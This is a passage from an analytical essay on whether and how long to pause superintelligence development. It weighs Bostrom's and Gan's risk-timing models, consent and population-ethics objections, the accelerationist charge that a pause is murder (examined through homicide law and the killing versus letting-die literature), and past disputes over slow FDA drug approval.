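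The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. In the top row, the best course for people alive today is to launch immediately and accept a 50% chance that everyone dies.

Discounting makes less difference here than in the choice between launching now and never launching. A rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 7.3 years to 7.8. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, people lose more by postponing it, so the best wait is 5.6 years.

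Bostrom's death rate is more doubtful. He gets 2.5 percent a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, as if people of every age were equally likely to die next year. Most of those deaths are decades away, and only about 0.75 percent of people die in a given year. In the model, a one-year delay therefore kills more than three times as many people as it would in reality. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the 7.3-year wait to almost 13 years. The right answer is between the two, because people now alive will grow older while they wait and die at a higher rate. Still, if Bostrom's other assumptions are kept, the delays he recommends are too short.

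The correction matters most when the starting risk is low. If the risk is 5 percent and research again removes a fifth of it each year, Bostrom's death rate implies that people should launch immediately, while the actual rate implies that they should wait a little over two years. An online post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, defends a five-year pause at the same 5 percent risk and accepts that people would die preventable deaths during it. If AI would otherwise end death, nearly 4 percent of people now alive would die because of the delay. For the pause to be worth that to people now alive, it would have to reduce the risk from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent, which is a lot to expect from five years of research, though not absurd.

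An average also obscures conflicts between people's interests. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying each year. If research removes a fifth of the extinction risk each year, the formula implies that this person should stop waiting once the risk falls to 31 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that a successful launch would bring, so under the formula they have no reason to accept any risk until they are older. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would move faster than his averages suggest.

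### Moving fast, then pausing before deployment

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can work only on weaker ones. Bostrom expects them to learn much more quickly once they have it, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally a long period in which little changes.

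He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner. In one, superintelligence would be ready in five years by default, but the best time to launch is after 1.3 years.

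Developers also shouldn't fix the length of that pause beforehand. In a further version of the model, they keep testing the system as they make it safer, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. The tests Bostrom imagines can identify a terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the decision about when to launch, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

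The burst of progress after the system exists is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured it. The advice to hurry also carries a practical risk that the model leaves out: developers who have raced to build the system may find it hard to pause when competitors are a few months behind.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds a cost that Bostrom omits. In Bostrom's model AI can kill everyone only at the launch. Gan assumes that a capable system is dangerous for as long as people are running it, even if they have stopped building stronger ones. In his model, a pause lowers the total risk only when

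*safety gained per month × danger still ahead > danger per month of standing still*

Gan's example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan inserts a 12-month pause at the start, during which research removes 8.3 percent of the later danger each month, leaving 36 percent of it after a year. The pause itself adds little risk because the early system isn't very dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 40 percent.

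Gan built this effect of a pause into his example by choosing the 8.3 percent so that the result would match the forecasters' own judgment of 40 percent. The example is still useful for illustrating what matters. Gan doesn't count deaths from disease, but they are easy to add. A year's delay would lose the lives of at most 0.75 percent of people alive, so if every catastrophe killed everyone, a 35-point drop in risk would save many times more lives than the delay lost. Even if the full-speed risk were only 5 percent, the same proportional cut would bring it below 2 percent, saving about four times as many lives as the delay lost. The losses would cancel out the benefit only if the original risk were around 1 percent.

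Whether a pause is justified depends less on whether the estimated risk of extinction is 5 percent or 75 percent than on how much a year of safety research would reduce that risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured this. If the research achieved almost nothing, a pause would delay cures and leave the risk almost unchanged.

Gan's model also gives less support to a late pause than Bostrom's does. In Gan's basic case, a month of pausing is worth most at the beginning and does harm after about month 16 of the 18, when the existing system has become too dangerous to keep running. Waiting for stronger models is clearly better only if safety research both gets more productive on them and stops benefiting from what researchers learned earlier. If both conditions hold, the best time to start is around month nine, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45. Whether to pause late therefore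 depends on whether people can safely study a superintelligence. Bostrom assumes they can, but many safety advocates disagree.

A badly designed pause could raise the risk as well. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause might go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into military projects. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to repeat it when it would help. He says his calculations don't support any particular policy on their own.

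### People who do not exist yet

Everything so far assumes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which changes the break-even point enormously.

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that if humanity eventually settles the surrounding galaxies, their stars could support a vast population, and that until then their energy is wasted. Even on his conservative estimate, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay.

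But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses perhaps a billionth of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. For people alive today, the equivalent figure was 0.75 of a percentage point.

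Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a pause. If AI would end death, a delay that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would do people alive today more harm than good, but it would be extremely good on the impersonal view.

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered readers who care only about existing people. He wrote that they should put some emphasis on speed and balance the danger of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe. So his 2026 paper does a calculation he had left open and doesn't retract the earlier paper.

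Barnett challenges the impersonal argument. He argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end any prospect of a flourishing future, but AI that wiped out humanity might build its own civilisation. If its members' lives had value, most of what Bostrom wanted to protect would survive. Barnett still thinks killing everyone alive would be a moral disaster, but he concludes that the main victims would be existing people, who also have an interest in getting medical advances soon.

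Some of Barnett's readers objected that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. They said AI systems would probably not care about what humans care about, so the universe would be worse by human standards. Barnett replied that humans disagree about what matters, and that, given the uncertainty, an AI civilisation might instead be better than ours.

That reply defeats the impersonal argument only if AI successors would be about as good as humans in expectation, and Barnett offers no evidence for this beyond our ignorance. We know human lives can be worth living, but an AI might have no experiences at all. If the chance of that is one in three, someone who takes the impersonal view should count an AI takeover as at least a one in three chance of losing everything, unless they expect an AI civilisation to be considerably better than a human one.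 With a break-even of one ten-millionth of a point, a third of the original loss is still more than enough to justify a long delay.

Barnett bases his practical advice on the size of the extinction risk, which can't settle whether to delay without some estimate of how quickly the risk would fall. He suggests that a person who puts the risk below about 15 percent has good reason to prefer acceleration, and that a very high risk, such as one above 50 percent, would make delay rational. In the timing model, a 5 percent risk can justify waiting two years, while even a 50 percent risk can fail to justify any delay if it barely falls over time.

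### Consent and what people want

Bostrom's paper upset some of his admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but calls the acceleration that Bostrom now seems to support "abhorrent". Häggström makes three main complaints.

Häggström argues that nobody should gamble with every human life unless the people at risk have agreed to it. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, which he admits may be too much, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

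This is a serious omission. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right about the odds, and in Bostrom's analogy the patient is eight billion people, most of whom have never heard the proposal. But governments would also be imposing a pause on people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. A vote would settle who decides, but it would still impose the result on the losing side. A launch that goes wrong is the larger imposition because it kills everyone, including those who voted against it, whereas most people would survive a short pause and could change their minds.

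Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences Bostrom's model assigns to them. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he says, they wouldn't answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question was mad. Many people also want their grandchildren to have a world to live in. Overriding these preferences on the grounds that people have misjudged their own interests would be paternalism that might kill them.

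Häggström's last complaint is about how Bostrom presents the argument. Bostrom states that he takes only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. He worries in particular about what the heads of AI companies will do with that conclusion.

Bostrom answered similar criticisms in an online discussion of the paper. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He treats it as one of several ethical theories in a "moral parliament", where each gets a share of the influence over a decision, and he thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He pointed out that he had written several papers from the impersonal view alone, and that this view is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on services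 for current citizens than on protecting future generations, whom they often leave with large debts.

His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. Governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. The critics' objection seems right, and it limits what the paper can show. The paper analyzes only one part of morality, so its analysis can be sound and still be a poor guide to action. Only careful readers will remember that restriction when a sentence about 170,000 deaths a day is quoted in a newspaper or a legislature.

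Bostrom said that the paper does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This argument covers living relatives but not a wish for humanity to continue, which was Häggström's point.

Other participants complained that the model left out some outcomes. One argued that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for instance if a few rulers controlled a superintelligence and everyone else had no means of resisting them. Adding such outcomes would lower the risk worth accepting and favour waiting, if waiting made them less likely.

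Another asked why Bostrom treats superintelligence as the only way to escape ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay. In his paper, he argues that if people became confident that a treatment would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, it could make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. Fewer people would die during the delay than now die in ten years. Anyone who accepts the argument that delay causes deaths therefore has a reason to fund ageing research now, whatever they think about AI.

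### Whether a pause would end

These comparisons assume that development resumes after a pause. If it never does, people alive today get their 40 years and lose the other 1,360, which on Bostrom's numbers is nearly as bad for them as extinction. When the extinction risk is low to begin with, a pause with a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent would have to cut that risk by almost five percentage points to compensate. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the required cut would be less than two points.

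The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause would be permanent. The writer attributes AI progress to steadily improving computer chips and a huge increase in investment. On this account, investors fund AI because progress looks exponential, and their funding keeps it looking that way. A pause would break this cycle, frightened investors would be slow to return, and the field would enter an "AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest collapse. The writer would rather accept a moderate risk of extinction than never build superintelligence.

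Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt is low and worrying about it is close to crazy. She compares it to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember that they want it. She also objects to the assumption that the present generation has to act because later ones can't be trusted to.

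The investment argument supports a slow restart better than it supports no restart. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so the same training run would cost less every year and depend less on investors willing to take large risks. Funding for AI research fell in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. Bostrom also mentions the opposite danger, that better chips and algorithms would accumulate during a pause and cause sudden, riskier progress when it ended. Opponents of a pause can fear that restarting would be too difficult or that progress would then be too fast, but the more likely they think one is, the less they should worry about the other.

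Politics could keep a pause going for longer than markets would. Many countries have banned human cloning and the editing of inherited genes for decades, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift the bans. Bostrom adds that it is always easy to put off a launch for another day. Leaders who are neither old nor ill will usually prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, younger leaders with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single worldwide authority would have no competitors. The comparison with cloning is limited, though, because human cloning offers very little to most people, while a cure for ageing would have billions of impatient supporters.

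Grace is probably right that "never" is unlikely, but she is talking about an extremely long time, and a much shorter pause would be permanent for some people. Roughly a quarter of those now alive will die in the next 30 years. On the impersonal view, a 30-year halt is trivial and only an endless one would be a catastrophe. But for a man of 75, a halt of 20 years is much the same as one of a thousand, so Grace's burning man has less reason to trust that he will be warm again.

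How a pause starts and stops affects these odds. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single leading company announces that it has stopped work on more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Bostrom likewise sees fewer dangers in a pause by a company that is ahead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. If such a pause failed, few people would die because of the delay. If every developer joined, no rival would be left to catch up, so they would need to agree on another test for when to start again.

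## Whether blocking a future cure can be murder

Suppose the delay argument is right, and a law that pauses AI development will lead to a million deaths that faster progress would have prevented. That alone wouldn't make the people who passed it murderers. A finance minister who moves money from hospitals to schools also makes a choice that leads to deaths, and almost nobody calls that murder. Andreessen needs a further reason to call a pause murder.

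### What murder requires

In England and Wales, murder means unlawfully killing another human being with intent to kill or cause grievous bodily harm. The suspect's act must be a substantial cause of the death but need not be the only one, according to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that appears in Open Casebook's *Homicide*. Under the code, a killing is murder if the killer acted purposely or knowingly, or was reckless in a way that showed "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The killing must also be unjustified and inexcusable, according to the textbook chapter *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*.

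No prosecutor will charge a legislator with murder for voting to pause AI development, but that doesn't settle whether the accusation is fair. In the ordinary sense of the word, murder is killing without justification, whether or not it is legal. Massacres that governments carried out under their own laws were murder in this sense.

A legislator who votes for a pause, a campaigner who demands one and a citizen who votes for the legislator have all acted, but they differ in how much they cause. A bill can't pass without legislators' votes, whereas a single citizen almost never changes the result of an election. The campaigner works through other people's decisions, which often breaks the causal link in criminal law. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 2007 ruling by Britain's highest court that someone who supplies a drug doesn't commit manslaughter if the user freely chooses to inject it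 and dies.

This defence has limits, because a person who hires an assassin is guilty too. The British philosopher Philippa Foot observes in *Killing and Letting Die* that having someone killed isn't strictly killing him but seems morally just the same. A campaigner who pressed for the bill and knew what it would do could therefore be an accomplice to murder, but only if the legislator is a murderer.

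A person can commit murder without wanting anyone to die, so the legislator's obvious defence, that he wants no deaths, is weaker than it looks. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo is a murderer even if he would have been glad for the passengers to survive. Under the Model Penal Code it is enough to be practically certain that death will follow, and English juries may find intent on similar grounds. A legislator who fully accepts the delay argument and votes for a ten-year pause knows that patients will die.

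But most legislators who favour a pause don't fully accept the delay argument, and the murder charge depends on their beliefs, not Andreessen's. A politician who thinks AI medicine is mostly hype may be badly wrong, but he hasn't knowingly killed anyone.

That leaves extreme recklessness. New York courts instruct juries that a person shows "depraved indifference" by not caring whether grievous harm results. Creating even a grave risk of death isn't enough by itself. Another textbook chapter, *§ 31.05 Murder*, describes risk-taking so serious that the killer "as good as" intended the death. A legislator who votes for a pause because he fears that AI will kill everyone is acting out of concern for human life. One who has never thought about the patients and wants only to punish technology companies comes closer to meeting the standard.

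### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

A common answer to the murder charge is that the cancer kills the patient, not the legislator. Foot explains why this might matter. She thinks of a death as the end of a fatal sequence, such as a poisoning or the progress of a disease, and asks who started that sequence or kept it going. Someone who sends poisoned food to a famine area has started one, while someone who buys a winter coat instead of giving the money to Oxfam has let one continue. In both cases people die who would have lived if that person had acted differently. But as the American philosopher James Rachels observed in his Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Killing and letting die* (2001), people who don't give to famine relief may feel guilty without considering themselves murderers.

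Foot compares two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide leaves a sixth to die elsewhere because there isn't time to save everyone. In the other, the sixth person is trapped on the road, and the driver would have to run him over to reach the five. One person dies and five live either way, yet most people think the driver may leave the sixth person but may not run him over. Foot explains the difference by arguing that people have a right against interference, and that overriding it usually takes a stronger reason than withholding help does.

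Her distinction doesn't excuse every failure to help. Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who plans to do so, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The second man seems as bad as the first, and Foot agrees, because he had a duty to save the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn thought that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that an unjustified letting die can be just as bad as an unjustified killing. So even if a pause only lets patients die, its supporters need a good reason for it.

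A legal ban also does more than let patients die, because it stops others from helping them. Suppose a man is bleeding to death, an ambulance is on its way, and a stranger parks a lorry across the only road. The stranger didn't wound the man, but he prevented the rescue, and many people would call him a murderer. This comparison is accelerationists' best argument for using the word. Legislators who ban AI development likewise stop willing researchers from working on cures, and they threaten to punish anyone who carries on.

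Philosophers disagree about how bad it is to prevent a rescue. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan examines cases in which someone removes a protection that would have saved a life. In his best-known example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy drags the net away, the enemy has killed the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he has only let the jumper die. McMahan counts the removal as letting die only if the person who removes the protection also provided it, and it either needs that person's continuing effort or hasn't yet begun to work.

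The enemy's malice might distort these judgments, so Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, gives both people the same good motive. A man needs a net to save his wife from a nearby fire. Woollard thinks he may take back his own net but may not take one that belongs to the person who is falling. She admits that ownership isn't all that matters. If he took back his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder.

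On McMahan's test, a laboratory that holds back its own model is in the firefighter's position, because it is withdrawing planned help that hasn't begun to work. A legislator who bans other people's models is closer to the enemy with the net. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers both, but his charge is far stronger against the legislator.

Matthew Hanser doesn't think preventing a rescue is a kind of killing. He imagines a car heading for a cliff and a rock that would stop it. Someone who moves the rock hasn't pushed the car over, but he hasn't just stood by either. Hanser puts this in a third category, preventing people from being saved, and considers it no worse than letting die, other things being equal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he thinks it is worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who takes them away. A legal ban has this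 feature, since the computers and the research belong to someone else. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should give up more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid letting someone die, but less than to avoid killing.

American courts have treated preventing a rescue as a serious wrong since at least 1889, when Maryland's highest court wrote that a husband had no power to keep medical help from a wife with cancer. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled against a deputy sheriff who had interfered with efforts to save a drowning boy. Judge Judith Rogers cited these cases in her dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). She quotes the general rule that a person who intentionally prevents necessary aid, without a privilege to do so, is liable for the resulting injury, which usually means paying compensation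 rather than being convicted of murder.

### Harm or cost

People also dispute the milder claim that a pause would harm patients. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper in 2026, one participant wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. For example, the participant argued, anyone who stopped a cancer cure from arriving in time would have harmed the patient, whatever they chose to call it. A critic objected to the word "harm". The critic wrote that patients don't sue a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, or an agency that refused to fund the work, but they do sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer.

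The first participant replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops an operation harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly blocks AI companies. The critic answered that the use of force doesn't determine who is harmed. A surgeon who chooses to walk out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, the critic said, while someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people who might have benefited from later discoveries. The first participant didn't see why it mattered whether anyone could sue or was legally liable, and thought the question was whether the death was a harm that people should try to prevent.

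The critic then conceded that a patient who dies suffers a harm, but held the disease responsible. In the critic's view, talk of "harm" makes regulators sound guilty, which unfairly burdens people who support regulation. It would be fairer to say that regulation has a "cost" in lives, the word Bostrom uses.

The first participant is right that a ban harms a patient who misses a cure because of it, and the rescue cases show that people can sometimes sue for that kind of harm. But harming someone isn't always wrong. A quarantine harms healthy people who lose their wages, and it may still be justified. Another reply pointed out that the cancer example assumes developing the cure endangers nobody else, which is the main point in dispute. The first participant accepted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, and didn't accuse anyone of murder.

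### How a pause differs from blocking an ambulance

The ambulance in the example is already on its way, whereas the cures that a pause would delay don't exist yet. The Abigail Alliance case shows how much this difference can matter. The alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, wanted access to experimental drugs that had passed only the first, small safety trials. It argued that lengthy trials and restrictions on early access amounted to "a death sentence".

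The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the alliance eight to two. The majority reasoned that the rule on preventing a rescue covers aid that a person needs to survive, and nobody yet knew whether these drugs worked. Only about 5 percent of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. Rogers replied that the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient, since the patients would die without the drugs even though the drugs might not save them.

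Her reply is a good one, and an accelerationist can take it further. A regulator who blocks a thousand drugs, each with a 5 percent chance of working, has probably blocked about fifty that work, and the people those drugs would have saved are dead even if nobody knows which drugs they were.

Still, chemists had already made the drugs that the alliance wanted. A pause would stop engineers from building a system that might later help other people design a drug, which others would then have to test, make and distribute. Hanser says nobody prevents a rescue unless the rescue was actually coming. Someone who grants the delay argument grants that the cures would have come, but need not grant that the legislator could have known it.

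The patients are also statistical victims, known only as a number in an estimate. Someone who leaves a bomb in a station can be guilty of murder without knowing who it will kill, but investigators can later identify the dead and trace each death to the bomb. After a pause in AI development, nobody could show that a particular patient would have lived had development continued. A murder prosecution would fail for that reason, though the deaths would still be real.

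Governments routinely make decisions about statistical victims. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety measures, and it can reject a measure that would cost far more than that per life saved. Some people die as a result. A few critics call deadly policies "social murder", but anyone who calls a pause murder in this sense must say the same of transport officials' decisions.

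The ambulance example also leaves out the people whom the rescue might kill. Suppose the ambulance's brakes may have failed and the road runs through a crowded market. If a police officer stops it and the patient dies, she may have made a terrible mistake, but she isn't a murderer. Foot thinks it would be wrong to make a substance that would save many people if making it would expose one person to deadly fumes, even though the death would be only a side effect.

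A legislator who pauses AI because it might kill everyone is trying to protect people, including the patients waiting for a cure. He may be badly wrong about the risk. But English law judges self-defence on the facts as the defendant honestly believed them to be, so even someone who kills a person he mistook for an attacker may not be guilty of murder. It would be odd to judge the legislator more harshly.

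The police officer also has the authority to close a road, and the stranger with the lorry does not. The majority in the Abigail Alliance case left it to the elected branches to balance the risks and benefits of medical technology, and invited the patients to make their case there. This answers who should decide, but a legislature can still decide wrongly. A government that blocked food convoys to a starving province would be killing people, even if it had the legal power to block them.

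Some legal scholars argue that a government can never claim merely to let people die. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule consider a state in which each execution would deter 18 murders. They argue that a state always chooses one set of policies over another, so a state that rejects the death penalty harms the people whom executions would have saved. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers that both sets of policies involve a lot of government activity, but the government kills people under only one of them. Accelerationists might welcome Sunstein and Vermeule's conclusion, since it would make the state responsible for deaths from slow medical progress, but it would also make the state responsible for any deaths from an AI that it chose not to ban.

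A ban could still deserve the word "murder", or come close. Suppose officials knew that a finished treatment was safe and effective, and blocked it to protect a rival company's profits. They would know that the treatment would save patients, and blocking it would not protect anyone else from harm. No pause that safety advocates have proposed is like this.

### The charge against AI builders

The murder charge against AI builders is stronger than Andreessen's in one respect. If a superintelligence killed everyone, its builders would have started the fatal sequence themselves, and most of the dead would have been healthy people who needed no rescue. In Foot's terms this is killing, and it closely resembles her example of the deadly fumes. The builders' hope of curing cancer would not excuse it.

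Murder requires a death, and no superintelligence has killed anyone. The nearest crime without a death is attempted murder, which the Crown Prosecution Service says requires an intent to kill, and AI builders don't intend to kill people. Supporters of a pause can also answer an accusation of murder by pointing out that no one has died from a general pause, because none has begun.

If AI did kill everyone, its builders' guilt would depend on what they had believed. A builder who sincerely puts the risk at one in a million isn't knowingly killing anybody, even if Yudkowsky and Soares turn out to be right, but one who puts it at one in ten and carries on is much more culpable. In 1946 Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had played a version of Russian roulette with a friend. He hadn't wanted to hurt his friend, but he had put one bullet in a revolver,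 held it against him and pulled the trigger three times.

Builders can reply that they do care whether people die. A company that delays a release because of a worrying safety test has some evidence for this, much more than one that ignores the test. Builders remain responsible even if, as they also say, someone else would build the same thing if they stopped. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to do it if the first hesitates. The first assassin is plainly a killer, although the victim would have died anyway.

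Many builders also claim that their own involvement makes a catastrophe less likely because their rivals are more careless. If true, this could justify what they do, but they need evidence for it, just as a legislator needs evidence that a pause would make AI safer.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Häggström's complaint about consent applies to legislators who order a pause as well as to AI builders, but there are good reasons to think what the builders do is worse.

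Frances Kamm points out that a person who is allowed to die loses only the life he would have had with the help of whoever let him die, while a person who is killed loses life he would have had without the killer's help. Patients who miss a cure because of a ban fall between these cases, because the years they lose depended on other people's help but not on the legislator's. A healthy 20-year-old killed by an AI loses years that didn't depend on AI.

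Quinn adds that a person's body isn't really his own if others may destroy it whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose. On this view, a company may not risk eight billion lives just because the gains would, on average, exceed the losses.

However, nobody can live without imposing some risk on others. Every driver risks killing a pedestrian. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything people do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict rule against doing harm would require them to do as little as possible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights, and found the question very hard to answer.

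The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a test for acceptable risk that doesn't depend on a particular number. Under this test, people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, put up with danger from cars partly because they also use cars, buses and ambulances. A superintelligence might pass if it carried a tiny risk and cured ageing for everyone, but it would fail if it carried a large risk and mainly enriched its owners.

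Some philosophers doubt that the difference between killing and failing to save can matter much morally. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that the distinction isn't important, in the right way, to the people who would suffer the harm. A woman who dies of a disease that AI would have cured loses as much as one killed by an AI. Even McMahan finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole life.

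Imposing a risk of death is probably worse than preventing a rescue when both lead to the same number of deaths on average, but it isn't worse if the risk is small enough. If a launch had one chance in a billion of killing everyone, it would cause about eight deaths on average among people now alive. On a person-affecting view, blocking the launch while millions died of diseases it would cure would be very hard to defend.

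### A standard that would convict both sides

To call supporters of a pause murderers, an accelerationist needs a fairly loose standard, such as that anyone who knowingly does something that leads to deaths on average is a murderer, whatever their reasons. The table applies this standard to a one-year delay that makes every treatment arrive a year late. The right-hand column gives the probability of extinction that would result in the same number of deaths on average, given a world population of about 8.3 billion.

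| Share of all deaths the AI would have prevented | Deaths from a one-year delay | Extinction risk with the same average death toll |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 1 in 130 |
| 10 percent | 6.2 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 percent | 620,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

If 620,000 deaths are enough to make a legislator a murderer, a one in 13,000 chance of extinction is enough to condemn an AI builder, because it amounts to about the same number of expected deaths. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. The same standard would also apply to the investors who fund their companies.

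An accelerationist can object that this ignores the people AI would save. But if those lives count in the builders' favour, the lives a pause might save have to count in the legislator's. Then neither is guilty unless their choice leads to more deaths than it prevents and they knew it would, and the standard no longer condemns people "whatever their reasons".

A builder who takes a one in 13,000 risk will almost certainly kill nobody, whereas a pause will certainly lead to deaths if the delay argument is right. Someone who takes a deadly risk and kills nobody isn't a murderer, but he is still to blame for taking it, just as the teenager in Pennsylvania would have been if all three chambers had been empty.

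Under a stricter standard, which requires an intent to kill or real indifference to whether people die, most people on both sides would be innocent of murder. A builder who thinks the risk is one in ten and doesn't care could still be guilty, as could a politician who knows that a ban will kill patients and wants it only to hurt a rival. An accuser would need evidence of what the accused person believed and cared about. Andreessen gives none in the manifesto, nor does a protester who shouts "murderer" at a laboratory's staff.

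## Earlier disputes in which delay was called killing

Most earlier disputes in which delay was called killing are old enough to show how well the accusations held up and what happened to the accused, but they can't settle whether Andreessen's charge is fair.

### Slow drug approval

Around 1960, pregnant women in dozens of countries took thalidomide, a sedative that left more than 10,000 babies with severe defects. Few Americans took it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective.

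In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious study of what this law cost. He found that the number of new drugs each year had halved, while the proportion of useless ones hadn't fallen. He judged usefulness largely by sales, reasoning that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they see it doesn't work. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) gives his estimate of the net cost in preventable sickness and death as $300 million to $400 million a year.

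Policymakers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. Another possible explanation for the decline was that chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less steeply.

Peltzman measured the loss in dollars and blamed a law, while later critics counted deaths and blamed the agency. The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok conclude in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". Others call the patients who died while a drug that could have saved them was waiting for approval an "invisible graveyard". Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and have lawyers, while nobody can identify the patients who died waiting.

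A commentator in The Daily Signal uses the phrase for people who died waiting for beta blockers, which slow the heart. In 1981 the FDA approved the first one for preventing second heart attacks and said it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The commentator multiplies this by about six years of delay to get as many as 100,000 deaths. But the large Norwegian trial that persuaded many doctors appeared only in 1981, so for most of those years nobody knew the drug would save so many people. In those years, British doctors also found that practolol, a beta blocker never sold in the United States, could damage patients' eyes and intestines, sometimes fatally.

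Unsafe drugs do kill people, and faster approval can let more of them through. In 2000 the reporter David Willman linked about 1,000 reported deaths to seven drugs that the FDA had approved in the 1990s and that companies later withdrew. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* gives the economists' reply, that Willman counted the harm from approving bad drugs but not the harm from delaying good ones. By their reasoning, faster approval is worthwhile if it leads to hundreds of deaths from bad drugs but saves thousands of patients. The arithmetic is correct, but both numbers need evidence, and the number of patients saved is much harder to measure.

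Unlike these writers, the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer accused a particular official of murder. In *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, Kramer (1988) told Fauci, who was in charge of federal AIDS research, "you make decisions that cost the lives of others. I call that murder." He also compared Fauci to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann.

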